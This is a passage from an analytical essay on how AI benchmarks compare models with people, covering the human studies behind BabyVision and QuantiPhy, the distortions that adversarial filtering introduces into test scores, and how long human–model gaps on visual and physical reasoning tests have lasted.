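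Agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, either. The reviewers could see the author's answer, and it is easier to accept an answer than to arrive at it independently. The facts could prove them all wrong about a falling letter, but an answer about who is paying the least attention in a meeting may be checkable only against other people's opinions. Guo and colleagues accept this for questions about beliefs and feelings, and treat scores on those questions as a measure of agreement with the annotators.

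One question is about what caused a pile of debris in a picture. The reference answer is that the picture doesn't show the cause, so GPT-6 Astra got no credit for suggesting an earthquake, and a person who made a reasonable guess would have failed too.

It is also unclear how quickly people reach their answers. Guo and colleagues define an intuitive inference as fast and automatic, but they don't report answer times or a time limit, and a quarter of the clips last more than five minutes. People said they were unsure about 63 of the questions but got 86% of those right. They may have reached those answers immediately without trusting them, or rewatched the clips and worked them out.

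## Easy for whom? Children in BabyVision, adults in QuantiPhy

BabyVision and QuantiPhy each have their own human study, and the two studies suggest very different levels of difficulty. BabyVision consists of picture puzzles for children, and its designers tried some of them on three-year-olds. The task in QuantiPhy is to say how big something in a video is or how fast it moves, and adults did only slightly better than the best model.

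### Puzzles from children's textbooks

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, set out to test visual skills that people develop before language or alongside it. They consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, and arrived at 22 types of puzzle in four groups:

- Fine discrimination (163 questions), such as finding the odd one out or matching a figure to its shadow.
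- Visual tracking (83), such as following one line through a tangle or finding the way through a maze.
- Spatial perception (91), such as counting stacked blocks when some of them are hidden.
- Pattern recognition (51), such as choosing the shape that continues a series.

In one tracking puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three colored trash bins. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed the newspaper's line correctly but swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core, apparently because it jumped to the wrong line at a crossing.

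To make the questions, the researchers picked about 100 sample images and searched the web for similar ones, which gave them about 4,000 candidates. They threw out images that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators then wrote a question, an answer and the steps that prove the answer. Two experts checked each question independently, and it stayed in only if both agreed on the answer and the reasoning. The final set has 388 questions.

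The puzzles are meant to need no language, but the questions average 26 words. A three-year-old can't read them, so an adult presumably read them aloud, and may have explained them too. Chen and colleagues don't describe how the youngest children were given the questions or how they answered.

### What the children's scores support

BabyVision tested 80 children from one school population, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. They had one 45-minute class period to answer 20 of the 388 questions, or a little over two minutes per question. On these 20 questions, most models scored lower than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model that consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

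Chen and colleagues write that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly, which their own results contradict. If the six-year-olds were 20 points ahead of Gemini, Gemini scored at most about 80%. The three-year-olds scored lower than Gemini, so they missed at least one question in five and possibly many more. The headline on the news site The Decoder, *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, has the same problem, since the best model did better than the three-year-olds.

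The comparison with six-year-olds is more convincing, but it rests on only 20 questions, so a gap of 20 points is four questions. For a model that gets about half right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 11 points, so with another 20 questions the gap could easily have been ten points larger or smaller. This is too imprecise to assign a model a mental age, and children at another school might not have done as well.

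For the full set, the researchers recruited 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree, who scored 94.1%. Some details are unclear, including whether the adults had a time limit, practice or pay. Some of the published scores also don't fit the description. For example, people scored 77.8% on the 12 puzzles about unfolding a cube. If all 16 had answered all 12, that would be 149.4 correct answers out of 192, but the number must be whole. Perhaps some people skipped some questions.

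Even so, 94.1% is good evidence that educated adults can solve nearly all of the puzzles. It is still unclear how quickly they solve them or how well people with less schooling would do.

### From 50% to 80%

The table compares the adults with the best model at launch and with results from November 2026. The last two columns are averages over four models, first with the ordinary images and then with ResVision, a method that changes how software resizes an image and how the model inspects parts of it.

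| | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview (January) | Four models, ordinary images | The same four with ResVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination | 92.3% | 53.7% | 42.3% | 78.1% |
| Visual tracking | 94.6% | 43.4% | 40.0% | 50.7% |
| Spatial perception | 94.7% | 46.2% | 39.7% | 68.1% |
| Pattern recognition | 97.8% | 53.9% | 64.1% | 90.4% |
| All | 94.1% | 49.7% | 44% | 72% |

Chen and colleagues' summary table swaps Gemini's scores for discrimination and spatial perception, so the figures here come from Gemini's scores on the individual puzzle types. The last two totals are averages weighted by the number of questions.

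Gemini was far ahead of its rivals at launch. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%, the best open model 22.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. About a third of the questions are multiple choice. If each has four options, guessing on those alone would give an overall score of about 9%, roughly five points below Claude's.

Scores have risen a lot since then, but mostly when models could use tools. The model card for *Kimi K2.6*, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, where some of BabyVision's designers work, compares five models. Without tools, the best scored 51.6%, hardly more than Gemini in January. When the models could write Python programs to process the image, all five improved, by 4 to 31 points, and the best reached 80.2%.

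*ResVision* (2026) found a similar jump without changing the models. The models' average score on fine discrimination nearly doubled, and their score on pattern recognition came within eight points of the adults' score. Their tracking score rose by only 11 points and stayed far below the human score.

Chen and colleagues argue that models score low because they turn a picture into something like a verbal description before reasoning about it, and so lose whatever words can't express, such as the exact curve of an edge. They call this the verbalization bottleneck, and it may well be part of the problem with tracking. When they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,400 similar puzzles, its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%.

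For fine discrimination, though, much of the difficulty seems to come from how the image reaches the model. Better resizing and inspection shouldn't have helped so much if the model lost the details only when putting them into words.

### How QuantiPhy scores an estimate

Li, Xiang and colleagues released *QuantiPhy* in December 2025 and presented it at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. They collected 569 videos from simulations, a lab and the internet, most of them two or three seconds long. The 3,355 questions ask for an object's size, speed or acceleration as a number.

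A video on its own shows distances only in pixels, so each question supplies one real measurement. Suppose the length of a yellow car is 5.67 m and the car is 135 pixels long in the picture. Each pixel then stands for 4.2 cm. If the car is 58 pixels wide, its real width is

58/135 × 5.67 m ≈ 2.44 m.

The correct answer is 2.43 m. The same scale converts speeds from pixels per second to meters per second. When objects move toward or away from the camera, the question also gives some distances from the camera.

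Exact matches would be too much to ask, so the score gives partial credit. It checks an answer against ten tolerances: 90%, 80% and so on down to 10%, and finally 5%. An answer earns a tenth of a point for each tolerance it falls within. In an example from the supplement to *QuantiPhy*, GPT-5.1 had to estimate the car's width without the video and answered 1.8 m. Its relative error was

|1.8 − 2.43| / 2.43 ≈ 26%.

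This is within the seven tolerances from 90% to 30% but not within 20%, 10% or 5%, so the answer scored 0.7. The supplement also gives a stricter list of tolerances, which would have given a score of 0.5, but Stanford's page for a competition based on the test, *The QuantiPhy Challenge* (2026), confirms the looser list.

So a reasonable guess about the width of a car earns 70% of the credit. The score also favors low guesses over high ones. An answer of half the true value earns 40%, while an answer of twice the true value earns nothing.

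### People are not very good at this either

The average human score was 55.6 out of 100, and GPT-5.1 scored 53.1. GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead in one of the four categories. People's estimates were rough, since answers that were all off by 30% to 50% would score 50 or 60.

This doesn't fit well with how *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), introduces the test, suggesting that most people could estimate the speed of a pool ball fairly accurately, while AI's answers vary wildly. The participants were undergraduates, graduate students and PhD researchers, some with advanced training in physics, engineering or mathematics, so they had more education than most people.

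Each participant watched 18 videos and answered one to three questions about each. They could replay the videos and use any method, including calculation. When they moved through a video by hand, they could stop only at whole seconds, but some questions were about a speed at 0.6 or 1.5 seconds. The models received every frame.

Li, Xiang and colleagues don't state how many people took part, so we can't calculate a margin of error for the 2.5-point gap, and it isn't clear that people did better than GPT-5.1. The best participants scored about 72, which the researchers treat as a human upper bound that models are far from reaching, but part of that lead is probably luck. If 20 equally good people each answered 36 questions, and scores on single questions had a standard deviation of 35 points, each person's average would have a standard error of 35/√36 ≈ 6 points. The best of the 20 would then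 typically score about 11 points above the group's average by chance.

A perfect measurer would score 100, since a computer can count pixels exactly. Li, Xiang and colleagues therefore consider a model's near-tie with people a poor result. That criticism is fair, but it is different from saying that the model fails at something people find easy.

### Taking away the video

Li, Xiang and colleagues reran the models on 161 questions, all about movement across the picture. In one run they removed the video. In another they kept it but multiplied the given measurement by a factor between 0.001 and 700, so that the correct answer changed by the same factor.

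| | Full test | 161 questions | Without the video | With an altered measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.6 | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.0 | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

GPT-5.1 kept about 70% of its score without the video, and GPT-5 scored higher without it than with it. The researchers conclude that models rely more on remembered facts about typical sizes and speeds than on what they are shown. Puyin Li, one of the lead researchers, called the models "very successful guessers" in the Stanford HAI article.

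The blind control shows that a model can score points on this test by guessing. It doesn't show that a model also guesses when it has the video, and GPT-5.1 scored 17 points higher with the video, which suggests that it made some use of the footage. Nobody gave the questions to people without the video, but a person who knows that a car is 5.67 m long could guess its width about as well as GPT-5.1 did.

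The altered measurements are a better test of whether a model uses its input. The results only partly support *QuantiPhy*'s claim that models' answers stayed close to real-world sizes whatever the prompt stated. A model that ignored the change and always answered the original question correctly would score about 1 on this test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29.9. If it was as accurate as usual whenever it used the altered measurement, it must have used it in about half of cases. The same rough calculation gives about a quarter for GPT-5.1 and about two thirds for Qwen3-VL-32B.

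One published example mixes the two. GPT-5.1 was told that the yellow car was 5,670 m long and answered that it was 2,268 m wide, exactly 0.4 times the length. The correct answer was 2,430 m. The model accepted the absurd length but seems to have used a typical width-to-length ratio for cars instead of measuring this one, and it still scored 0.9.

GPT-5.1's answer about a simulated basketball is clearer evidence that it relied on remembered facts. The ball accelerated at only 1.18 m/s², but the model answered 9.8, the textbook value for falling objects. A ball accelerating at 9.8 m/s² drops about 4.9 m in its first second, compared with about 0.6 m at 1.18 m/s², a difference that should be obvious to anyone who watches the video.

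All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), warns against inferring ability directly from a score. Firestone distinguishes competence, which is what a person or system knows or can do in principle, from performance, which is what they do under particular conditions. Someone who loses track of a long, nested sentence may know the grammar but run out of memory. Linguists and infant researchers have long used this distinction, and Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need it too.

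On BabyVision, the models in the November study scored 44% or 72% depending on how they received the images, so the lower score can't measure ability alone. On QuantiPhy, the wording of the prompt made just as much difference. The standard prompt told models to give only a number. When the researchers instead led them through the calculation in four steps, GPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 27.7 and GPT-5's rose from 34.2 to 53.7.

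A high score can also mislead, as the 0.9 for the car's width shows. The Python results on BabyVision are harder to judge. A short program can solve a maze by filling in dead ends, which is fine if only the solution matters. But a model that solves it this way hasn't shown that it can follow a line by looking, as the children did.

One could use this distinction to excuse any failure by claiming that the right prompt would have revealed the ability, but that claim becomes less plausible each time a different approach fails. On BabyVision's tracking tasks, for example, ResVision helped little and extra training didn't help. Chen and colleagues also let three image generators draw their solutions onto the puzzles, which should suit a task that people solve with a finger or a pencil. None drew a correct path through any maze. The generators are different models from the ones that answer in text,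 so their failure is only supporting evidence, but a real gap in ability is the most likely explanation for the tracking results.

Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each so that it tests the same thing. For QuantiPhy, researchers could give people an on-screen ruler that counts pixels. If people still scored 55, their problem would be with the method rather than their eyesight. Researchers could instead ask both people and models which of two balls is faster, which requires no units.

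### What a human baseline needs

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, turned advice from measurement theory into a checklist and used it to review 115 human baselines. They found that the usual methods are often not rigorous or well documented enough to support claims about whether people or models perform better. Much of the advice would be routine in a psychology experiment.

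A test's designers should first report who took part and how they were chosen. The right participants depend on the claim. One expert is enough to show that a question has an answer, but showing that most adults find it easy requires members of the general public who didn't help make the test.

The precision of a human average depends on the number of people tested as well as the number of questions. If individuals' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of three people has a standard error of 8/√3 ≈ 4.6 points, and the average of 16 people has a standard error of 2 points. All three VPCT volunteers got perfect scores, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if only 37% of people could do it (0.37³ ≈ 5%). The true share is surely higher for such simple diagrams, but a sample of three is too small to rule out 37%.

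Time, pay and practice can all change people's scores. A person with two minutes and a pencil may solve a puzzle they would miss at a glance, so a test of intuition should record how long people take. Without a reward for correct answers, some people will rush. A reward can also backfire, as paying people per solved game may have done in ARC-AGI-3. Letting people practice is fine if the models get worked examples too.

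People and models should also answer the same questions, from the same input and in the same format, and be scored by the same rule. Where that isn't practical, as with ARC grids, the designer can report the differences and test the ones that seem likely to matter. In a video test, for example, half of the participants could see only the still frames that the model gets.

Finally, the average should come with the spread of individual scores and a score for each question. An average of 90% could mean that people each miss a different tenth of the questions, or that everyone misses the same tenth. In the second case, the answer key may be wrong.

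### How the tests compare

| Test | People | Human score | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, BilliardPhys-Bench, DominoBench | None | None | No evidence that people find them easy |
| Physion | 688 | 71% | Many people failed |
| IntPhys 2 | Three raters per video | 92.4% | Majority verdict, after ten practice videos |
| BlackSwanSuite | One expert | 85% to 95% | Says nothing about how people differ |
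| VPCT | Three volunteers | 100% | Very few people |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public, ten per game | At least two solved each game | A typical person may fail; people saw pictures, models got numbers |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | Plans of 12 apartments | 0.586 | The models drew all 50 |
| Same Space or Not | Ten adults, 100 items each | 83.3% | Small group |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Twenty paid annotators | 93.1% | Reviewers had kept only questions they agreed on |
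| BabyVision, adults | 16 graduates | 94.1% | No report of time, pay or practice |
| BabyVision, children | 80, from one school population | Six-year-olds about 20 points above the best model | Only 20 questions |
| QuantiPhy | Students and researchers, number not stated | 55.6 | People could stop the video only at whole seconds |

The adult scores above 90% all come from small groups, several of which were made up of graduates, experts or paid annotators. The two studies with hundreds of participants, for Physion and ARC-AGI-3, are also the ones in which many people failed. Because the tasks differ, larger groups wouldn't necessarily do worse on the other tests, and VPCT would probably still look easy with 300 volunteers. But nobody has checked whether the general public finds most of these tests easy.

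Checking wouldn't take much work. If 50 people from the general public each answered 40 BabyVision questions, every question would get about five answers. At 30 seconds per question, a session would take 20 minutes. The designers would then know which questions nearly everyone answers correctly and how long people need, and could report models' scores on those questions separately.

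## Keeping only the items a model gets wrong

A designer can widen the gap between people and models by choosing items that lower the models' score. In adversarial filtering, the designer keeps only the items that one or more chosen models get wrong. This guarantees that current models do badly on the test, but it also changes what their scores mean. Software can filter a pool of finished items, or people can write questions while a live model tries to answer them.

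### SWAG and HellaSwag

The best-known automatic case began with video captions. In *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a model reads the caption of one moment in a video and the start of the next caption, then picks the right ending from four. If a woman has just sat down at a piano on stage, the right ending is that she sets her fingers on the keys. The correct endings came from the real captions. For the wrong ones, a language model wrote 1,023 candidates per question, and software chose among them in four steps:

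1. Give each question a small set of the wrong endings.
2. Train simple classifiers on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other 20%, replace wrong endings that the classifiers spotted easily with ones that they find harder to spot.
4. Split the questions at random again, and repeat until the classifiers stop getting worse.

The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Human workers then removed endings that were gibberish or too plausible. People scored 88% on the finished test, and the best model scored 59%.

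Google's language model BERT came out the same year and soon scored over 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how in *HellaSwag*. BERT still scored 74.8% without the first caption, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending. It had largely learned to recognize machine-written text. The filter had removed only the clues that its own simple classifiers could detect, and BERT could detect others.

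HellaSwag, the replacement, used a better language model, GPT, to write the wrong endings and the largest version of BERT to filter them. It also added how-to articles to the video captions. Filtering at first made the caption questions hard for people too, and they scored only 60%. Several rounds of human checks, which replaced wrong endings that sounded realistic, raised their score to 94%. On the finished test, the majority vote of five people was right 95.6% of the time, while BERT scored 47.3%. Zellers and colleagues estimated that reaching the human score without better methods or hardware would take a billion hours on a graphics card.

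Results in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) imply that Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scores about 92% on HellaSwag and about 70% when given only the four endings. An automatic review with Gemini 2.5 Flash found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85% of the questions, which may be how a newer model rules them out. So HellaSwag had the same weakness as SWAG, though it took a stronger model to exploit it.

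### Two equally good models

Filtering distorts scores even when the items have no shortcuts. Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate items and two models, A and B. Each model has 300 items that it never solves, and 150 of these are the same for both. Each model solves each of its other 700 items 80% of the time, so both score 0.8 × 700 / 1,000 = 56%.

The designer runs model A once and keeps the 440 items it gets wrong, which are the 300 it never solves and 140 (a fifth) of the other 700. The table shows how both models then do on the finished test.

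| Items kept | Number | A solves on a new run | B solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model ever solves them | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B can solve them | 150 | 0 | 120 |
| Only A can solve them | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| Both can solve them | 110 | 88 | 88 |
| Total | 440 | 112 (25%) | 208 (47%) |

A scored 0% on these items in the designer's filtering run by construction. If the designer publishes that figure, it understates A's performance even on the same items the next day. The rise from 0% to 25% is regression to the mean. Results selected for being extreme are extreme partly because of luck, which doesn't carry over to a second run.

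This makes later progress look larger than it is. Suppose A's successor can also solve 50 of the 300 items that A never could, again getting each right four times in five. It would score 60% on all 1,000 items, four points more than A. On the filtered test it would score about 35%, and a chart that started at A's 0% would show a jump of about 35 points, 25 of them due to regression to the mean.

A second run removes the bad luck, but the test is still unfair to A, which trails B by 22 points although the two are equally good. This is because the test contains every item that A can't solve and only 180 of the 300 that B can't. Even a worse model can score highest. Suppose model C never solves 400 of the 1,000 items, and its failures are unrelated to A's. It scores 48% on the full set and would score about 48% on the filtered set, slightly ahead of B and far ahead of A.

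In the position paper *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn that a new model can top the leaderboard of a filtered test by making fewer errors than the filter model, or simply by making different ones. They also argue that filtering can remove whole skills from a test if the filter model already has them, even when the task requires those skills. They note that one could build a test from any imperfect model's errors.

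### Questions written against a live model

When people write the questions, the filtering happens as they write. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a text benchmark about whether one statement follows from another, a writer proposed an item and a model answered it immediately. The writer tried to find an item that the model got wrong but another person would get right, and other people checked the ones the model missed. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, describes an early visual version, Adversarial VQA, in which a model might count the cats in a picture correctly but fail to count the cartoon drawings on the cat's tie.

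Scale AI's *VISTA* applied the method to harder questions about photographs, charts and diagrams. It assigned each writer a model, and the writer had to find an image and a question that the model got wrong. The model also had to fail without the image, to check that the question required looking at it. This check adds little, because a model that fails with the image will nearly always fail without it. A useful test without the image would need a different model, or questions that the original model can answer with the image.

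Sixteen Scale AI employees, with three minutes per question and internet access, got 55.4% right on a sample of 101 VISTA questions. The best models score about the same, with 54.7% for a March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53.9% for GPT-5.4 Pro from March 2026. Scale AI doesn't name the assigned models, so readers can't tell which scores the selection lowered.

The papers on two newer visual tests describe this filtering more openly. One test is *WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Upadhyay and colleagues' benchmark of the same name for video generators. Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues collected 2,000 varied images and rewrote the question for each until at least one of three or four leading models got it wrong. They list which models they used and for how many questions, and mark those models in the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score,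 64.0%, even though it was one of the models used for filtering.

That doesn't show that the filtering was harmless. Gemini 3.1 Pro was used to filter only 542 questions, and each of those qualified if any one of four models got it wrong. Under that rule, most questions probably qualified because the weakest model failed them. Separate scores for the 542 questions and the rest would show how much the filtering lowered Gemini's score.

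For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in a graduate course to write questions that look easy to people but that the leading chatbots of October 2025 failed. After cleaning, 235 remained, of which about 43 ask about an image and about 109 are text only. The rest ask for a picture. The researchers later ran two models from the time when the students wrote the questions, and two newer ones, four times each:

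| | Image questions | Text questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% | 83.3% |

The students picked questions that chatbots got wrong, yet two leading models of 2025 answered more than a third of the image questions and well over half of the text questions correctly. GPT-5 solved 51% of the image questions at least once in four attempts. The chatbots probably failed some questions by chance when the students tested them, but the students may also have used other models or lower reasoning settings.

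The older models' scores are therefore the right starting point for measuring progress. On the image questions, Gemini improved by 31 points between the two versions, whereas counting from zero would give 67. With so few questions, the standard error of each score is six or seven points. Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human baseline and that the questions may be biased toward the weaknesses of the two models that students mainly wrote them against.

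### How large the distortions are

The most thorough measurement of this kind of filtering used text benchmarks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four test sets with each of 18 language models. For each model, they trained many weak classifiers on its representations of the items, dropped the items that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few items qualified for removal.

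Filtering made the tests harder for every type of model. On one test, most models had scored 80% to 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would score about 33%. But nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter was a model of the same kind, and none rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the tested copies separately from the filtering copies, so the fall wasn't just due to one copy repeating its chance errors. Models built from the same base seem to share weaknesses, as A and its successor do.

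The order of the other models also changed from filter to filter. Some of that is noise, because when all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few items can move one of them several places in the ranking.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in *Adversarial NLI*. In its second and third rounds, people wrote the items to fool a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored at chance on these items, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. The researchers studied only two datasets written against a live model, so they drew no firm conclusion about that method.

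HellaSwag is a partial exception, because BERT was its filter model and still had the highest score of all the models tested. The others were considerably weaker, and the software had replaced wrong endings instead of dropping whole questions. Serving as the filter evidently did lower BERT's score a lot. In a separate experiment on the how-to articles, before human checks, the large version of BERT scored about 41% when it had done the filtering and 63% when a version a third of its size had done it.

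*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (November 2026) measured regression to the mean by reanalyzing a test of whether AI agents do better with written instructions called skills. The researchers selected the cases in which an agent had succeeded at least 80% of the time without skills. Skills seemed to lower the success rate in these cases by 16.1 points, but the difference was 0.5 points on runs that weren't used for the selection. When the researchers selected the cases in which skills seemed to do harm, the average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9, so most of the apparent harm was luck but some was real.

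A filter built with one model may not work for a better one. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and showed models only the four answer options. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right one 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku got right in at least five of eight attempts, with the options in different orders. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the chance level of 25%, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

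Most of the other models that Ovcharov tested scored close to chance after a correction for their preference for certain positions, so the filter's flaw was visible only with a sufficiently strong model. Ovcharov's test used legal texts, and the results may differ for questions about video. But CausalVQA used the same kind of filter with a Llama model, and a different text-only model could still answer some of the remaining questions.

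### Hard items and wrong answer keys

A correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so keeping only the items that models fail raises the share of items with wrong keys. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 items in the example have a wrong key and neither model gives the answer in the key. All 30 survive the filter, and their share rises from 3% of the original set to about 7% of the 440 items kept.

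Phang and colleagues studied two datasets in which five people had labeled each item, and found that stronger filter models left items on which those people agreed less. Low agreement can mean that the answer key is wrong, that the item is ambiguous, or that it is hard. All three lower a good model's score when a test accepts only one answer.

Such items seem to be common in visual tests. Of the 1,200 questions written for VISTA, 442 failed quality control, often because the question was ambiguous or the answer was wrong. *DatBench* (2026), the DatologyAI Team's cleaned-up collection of existing image benchmarks, took the items that all 27 of its small models got wrong and had GPT-5.2 check each one against the official answer. This check removed 42% of all the spatial reasoning items, mostly because the image was too blurred or coarse to show the answer, and 24% of MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style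 questions. A model judge can mistake a hard but valid item for a faulty one, so these two percentages may be too high.

Filtering by human agreement, as in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, removes many of these items, but it also raises the human score. A test that used both filters would widen the gap between human and model scores by raising the first and lowering the second.

### What filtering is good for

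The main argument for filtering is that it reduces checking work. People have to check every item, and an item that all models solve every time doesn't help show which model is better. Filtering also leaves room for scores to rise, which makes improvements easier to detect. Bowman and Dahl oppose building benchmarks this way, but they partly support this point when they note that reliably detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. According to the survey, writers can also find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, and can write new items when models improve.

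This justifies dropping items that every model solves reliably, but not the 560 items that the designer drops in the example. On a new run, A would solve 80% of them and B only 63%, so dropping them removes the evidence that A is as good as B.

Filtering with more than one model seems an obvious remedy. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), for instance, describes a benchmark of real people's questions about images that used three models from different companies to remove the easy ones. The effect depends on the rule. Here are several rules applied to the same 1,000 items, with 30 wrong keys:

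| An item stays if | Items kept | A, new run | B, new run | Wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No filter) | 1,000 | 56% | 56% | 3% |
| A fails once | 440 | 25% | 47% | 7% |
| A fails three times in a row | 306 | 1% | 40% | 10% |
| A or B fails once | 648 | 43% | 43% | 5% |
| A and B both fail once | 232 | 18% | 18% | 13% |

Repeating the filter run removes the effect of lucky and unlucky answers, so A's score barely changes afterward, but the comparison with B becomes even less fair. Filtering with both models treats them alike, though a third model with unrelated failures would still score higher than both. Keeping only the items that both models fail gives the hardest test and the largest share of wrong answer keys. Phang and colleagues likewise expected that combining filter models might make the rankings fairer but wouldn't resolve disputed labels.

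Other remedies take little work. The designer can run the filter model again on the finished test and publish that score, which in the example would be 25% instead of 0%. It's better still to leave the filter model and its close relatives out of the ranking, or at least to mark them, as Yin and colleagues do. Someone who hasn't seen the models' answers can check the items that every model fails. *DatBench* uses its model judge for a similar check, and reserves up to a fifth of each test for unsolved items that pass.

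Designers could also publish a random sample of the candidate items from before the filtering, checked for errors in the same way. If A and B both score 56% on that sample, readers will know that the 22-point gap on the main test comes from the selection. It also helps to state plainly how the filtering affects scores. FirstPrinciples' *AI faces a tough physics exam* (2025), an article about a filtered benchmark of university physics problems with diagrams, warns that the models' scores may look disproportionately low because the easier problems were removed.

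## How long the gaps have lasted, and what a stale result misleads about

Filtering affects how badly models do when a test comes out. How long they go on doing badly varies a great deal:

| Test | Released | First best score | People | Latest best score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020) | Not reported | 98.5% (November 2026) | 83 or more |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5% | Every task solved by someone | 95.8% (November 2026) | 20 |
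| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Each game solved by at least two of ten | 100% (November 2026) | 8 |
| VPCT | By April 2025 | Below 50% | 100% | 91% (November 2025) | 7 |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | May 2026 | 0.362 | 0.586 | 0.586 (October 2026) | 5 |
| Physion++ | 2023 | Slightly above 50% | 60% | 58.1% (August 2026) | 32 or more |
| BabyVision | January 2026 | 49.7% | 94.1% | 80.2% with Python (by June 2026) | 5 at most |
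| Humanity's Sixth Sense | October 2026 | 53.6% | 93.1% | 55.4% | 2 at most |
| BlackSwanSuite, Detective | 2024 | 65.1% | 90.0% | None found | |
| MVPBench | June 2025 | 40.2% (open models) | 92.9% | None found | |
| IntPhys 2, held-out | June 2025 | 56.4% | 92.4% | None found | |
| CausalVQA, single answers | June 2025 | 71.6% | 84.8% | None found | |
| QuantiPhy | December 2025 | 53.1 | 55.6 | None found | |
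| EscherVerse | 2026 | 57.3% | 90.6% | None found | |
| SpaceCast-Bench | 2026 | 58.0% | 87.2% | None found | |
| Same Space or Not | 2026 | 39.7% | 83.3% | None found | |

The months are counted from a test's release to its latest best score, so models may have come close to that score earlier. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% after six months. Someone may have tested a newer model even where the entry is "None found". A company may have published a score in a model card, and Meta's leaderboard accepts new entries.

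### Closed, still open and unknown

Models have matched or nearly matched people on all three versions of ARC-AGI, on VPCT and on Blueprint-Bench 2. This took five to eight months on VPCT, ARC-AGI-3 and Blueprint-Bench 2. It took much longer on ARC-AGI-1, but more than half of the rise in scores came in the last two years. ARC-AGI-1 may have lasted so long more because models improved slowly at first than because of how its puzzles were designed.

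Similar scores don't always mean that the gap between models and people has closed. On Physion++, GPT-5.5 came within two points of people but gave the same answer to both clips in most of the matched pairs. On Blueprint-Bench 2, the human score is probably low because of how the software numbers the rooms.

Gaps remain on both BabyVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense. On BabyVision, models using Python have closed (80.2 − 49.7)/(94.1 − 49.7) ≈ 69% of the original gap, but models without tools have closed only about 4%. The top score on Humanity's Sixth Sense has hardly risen in two months, but that is too short a time to tell how long the gap will last.

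For the other eight tests, the length of the gap is unknown. MVPBench, IntPhys 2 and CausalVQA are 18 months old, but their age is not evidence that their gaps have lasted that long. A model capable of matching people could have appeared soon after the tests were released, without anyone running it on them. Averaging only the known lifetimes would underestimate how long gaps last, because it leaves out every gap that is still open.

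Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, concludes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, but the same chapter also says harder tests stay useful for a few years. The table has examples of both. The survey cites Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with over 12,000 questions, just over four points separate the 15 best models.

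### Saturated or only stuck

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish two situations in which a test no longer separates the best models. The test is saturated if those models score near its ceiling, and stagnant if they still score far below it. A new type of model or a better way of running the test may end stagnation. Neither definition uses the human score, since models can overtake people and still differ from one another.

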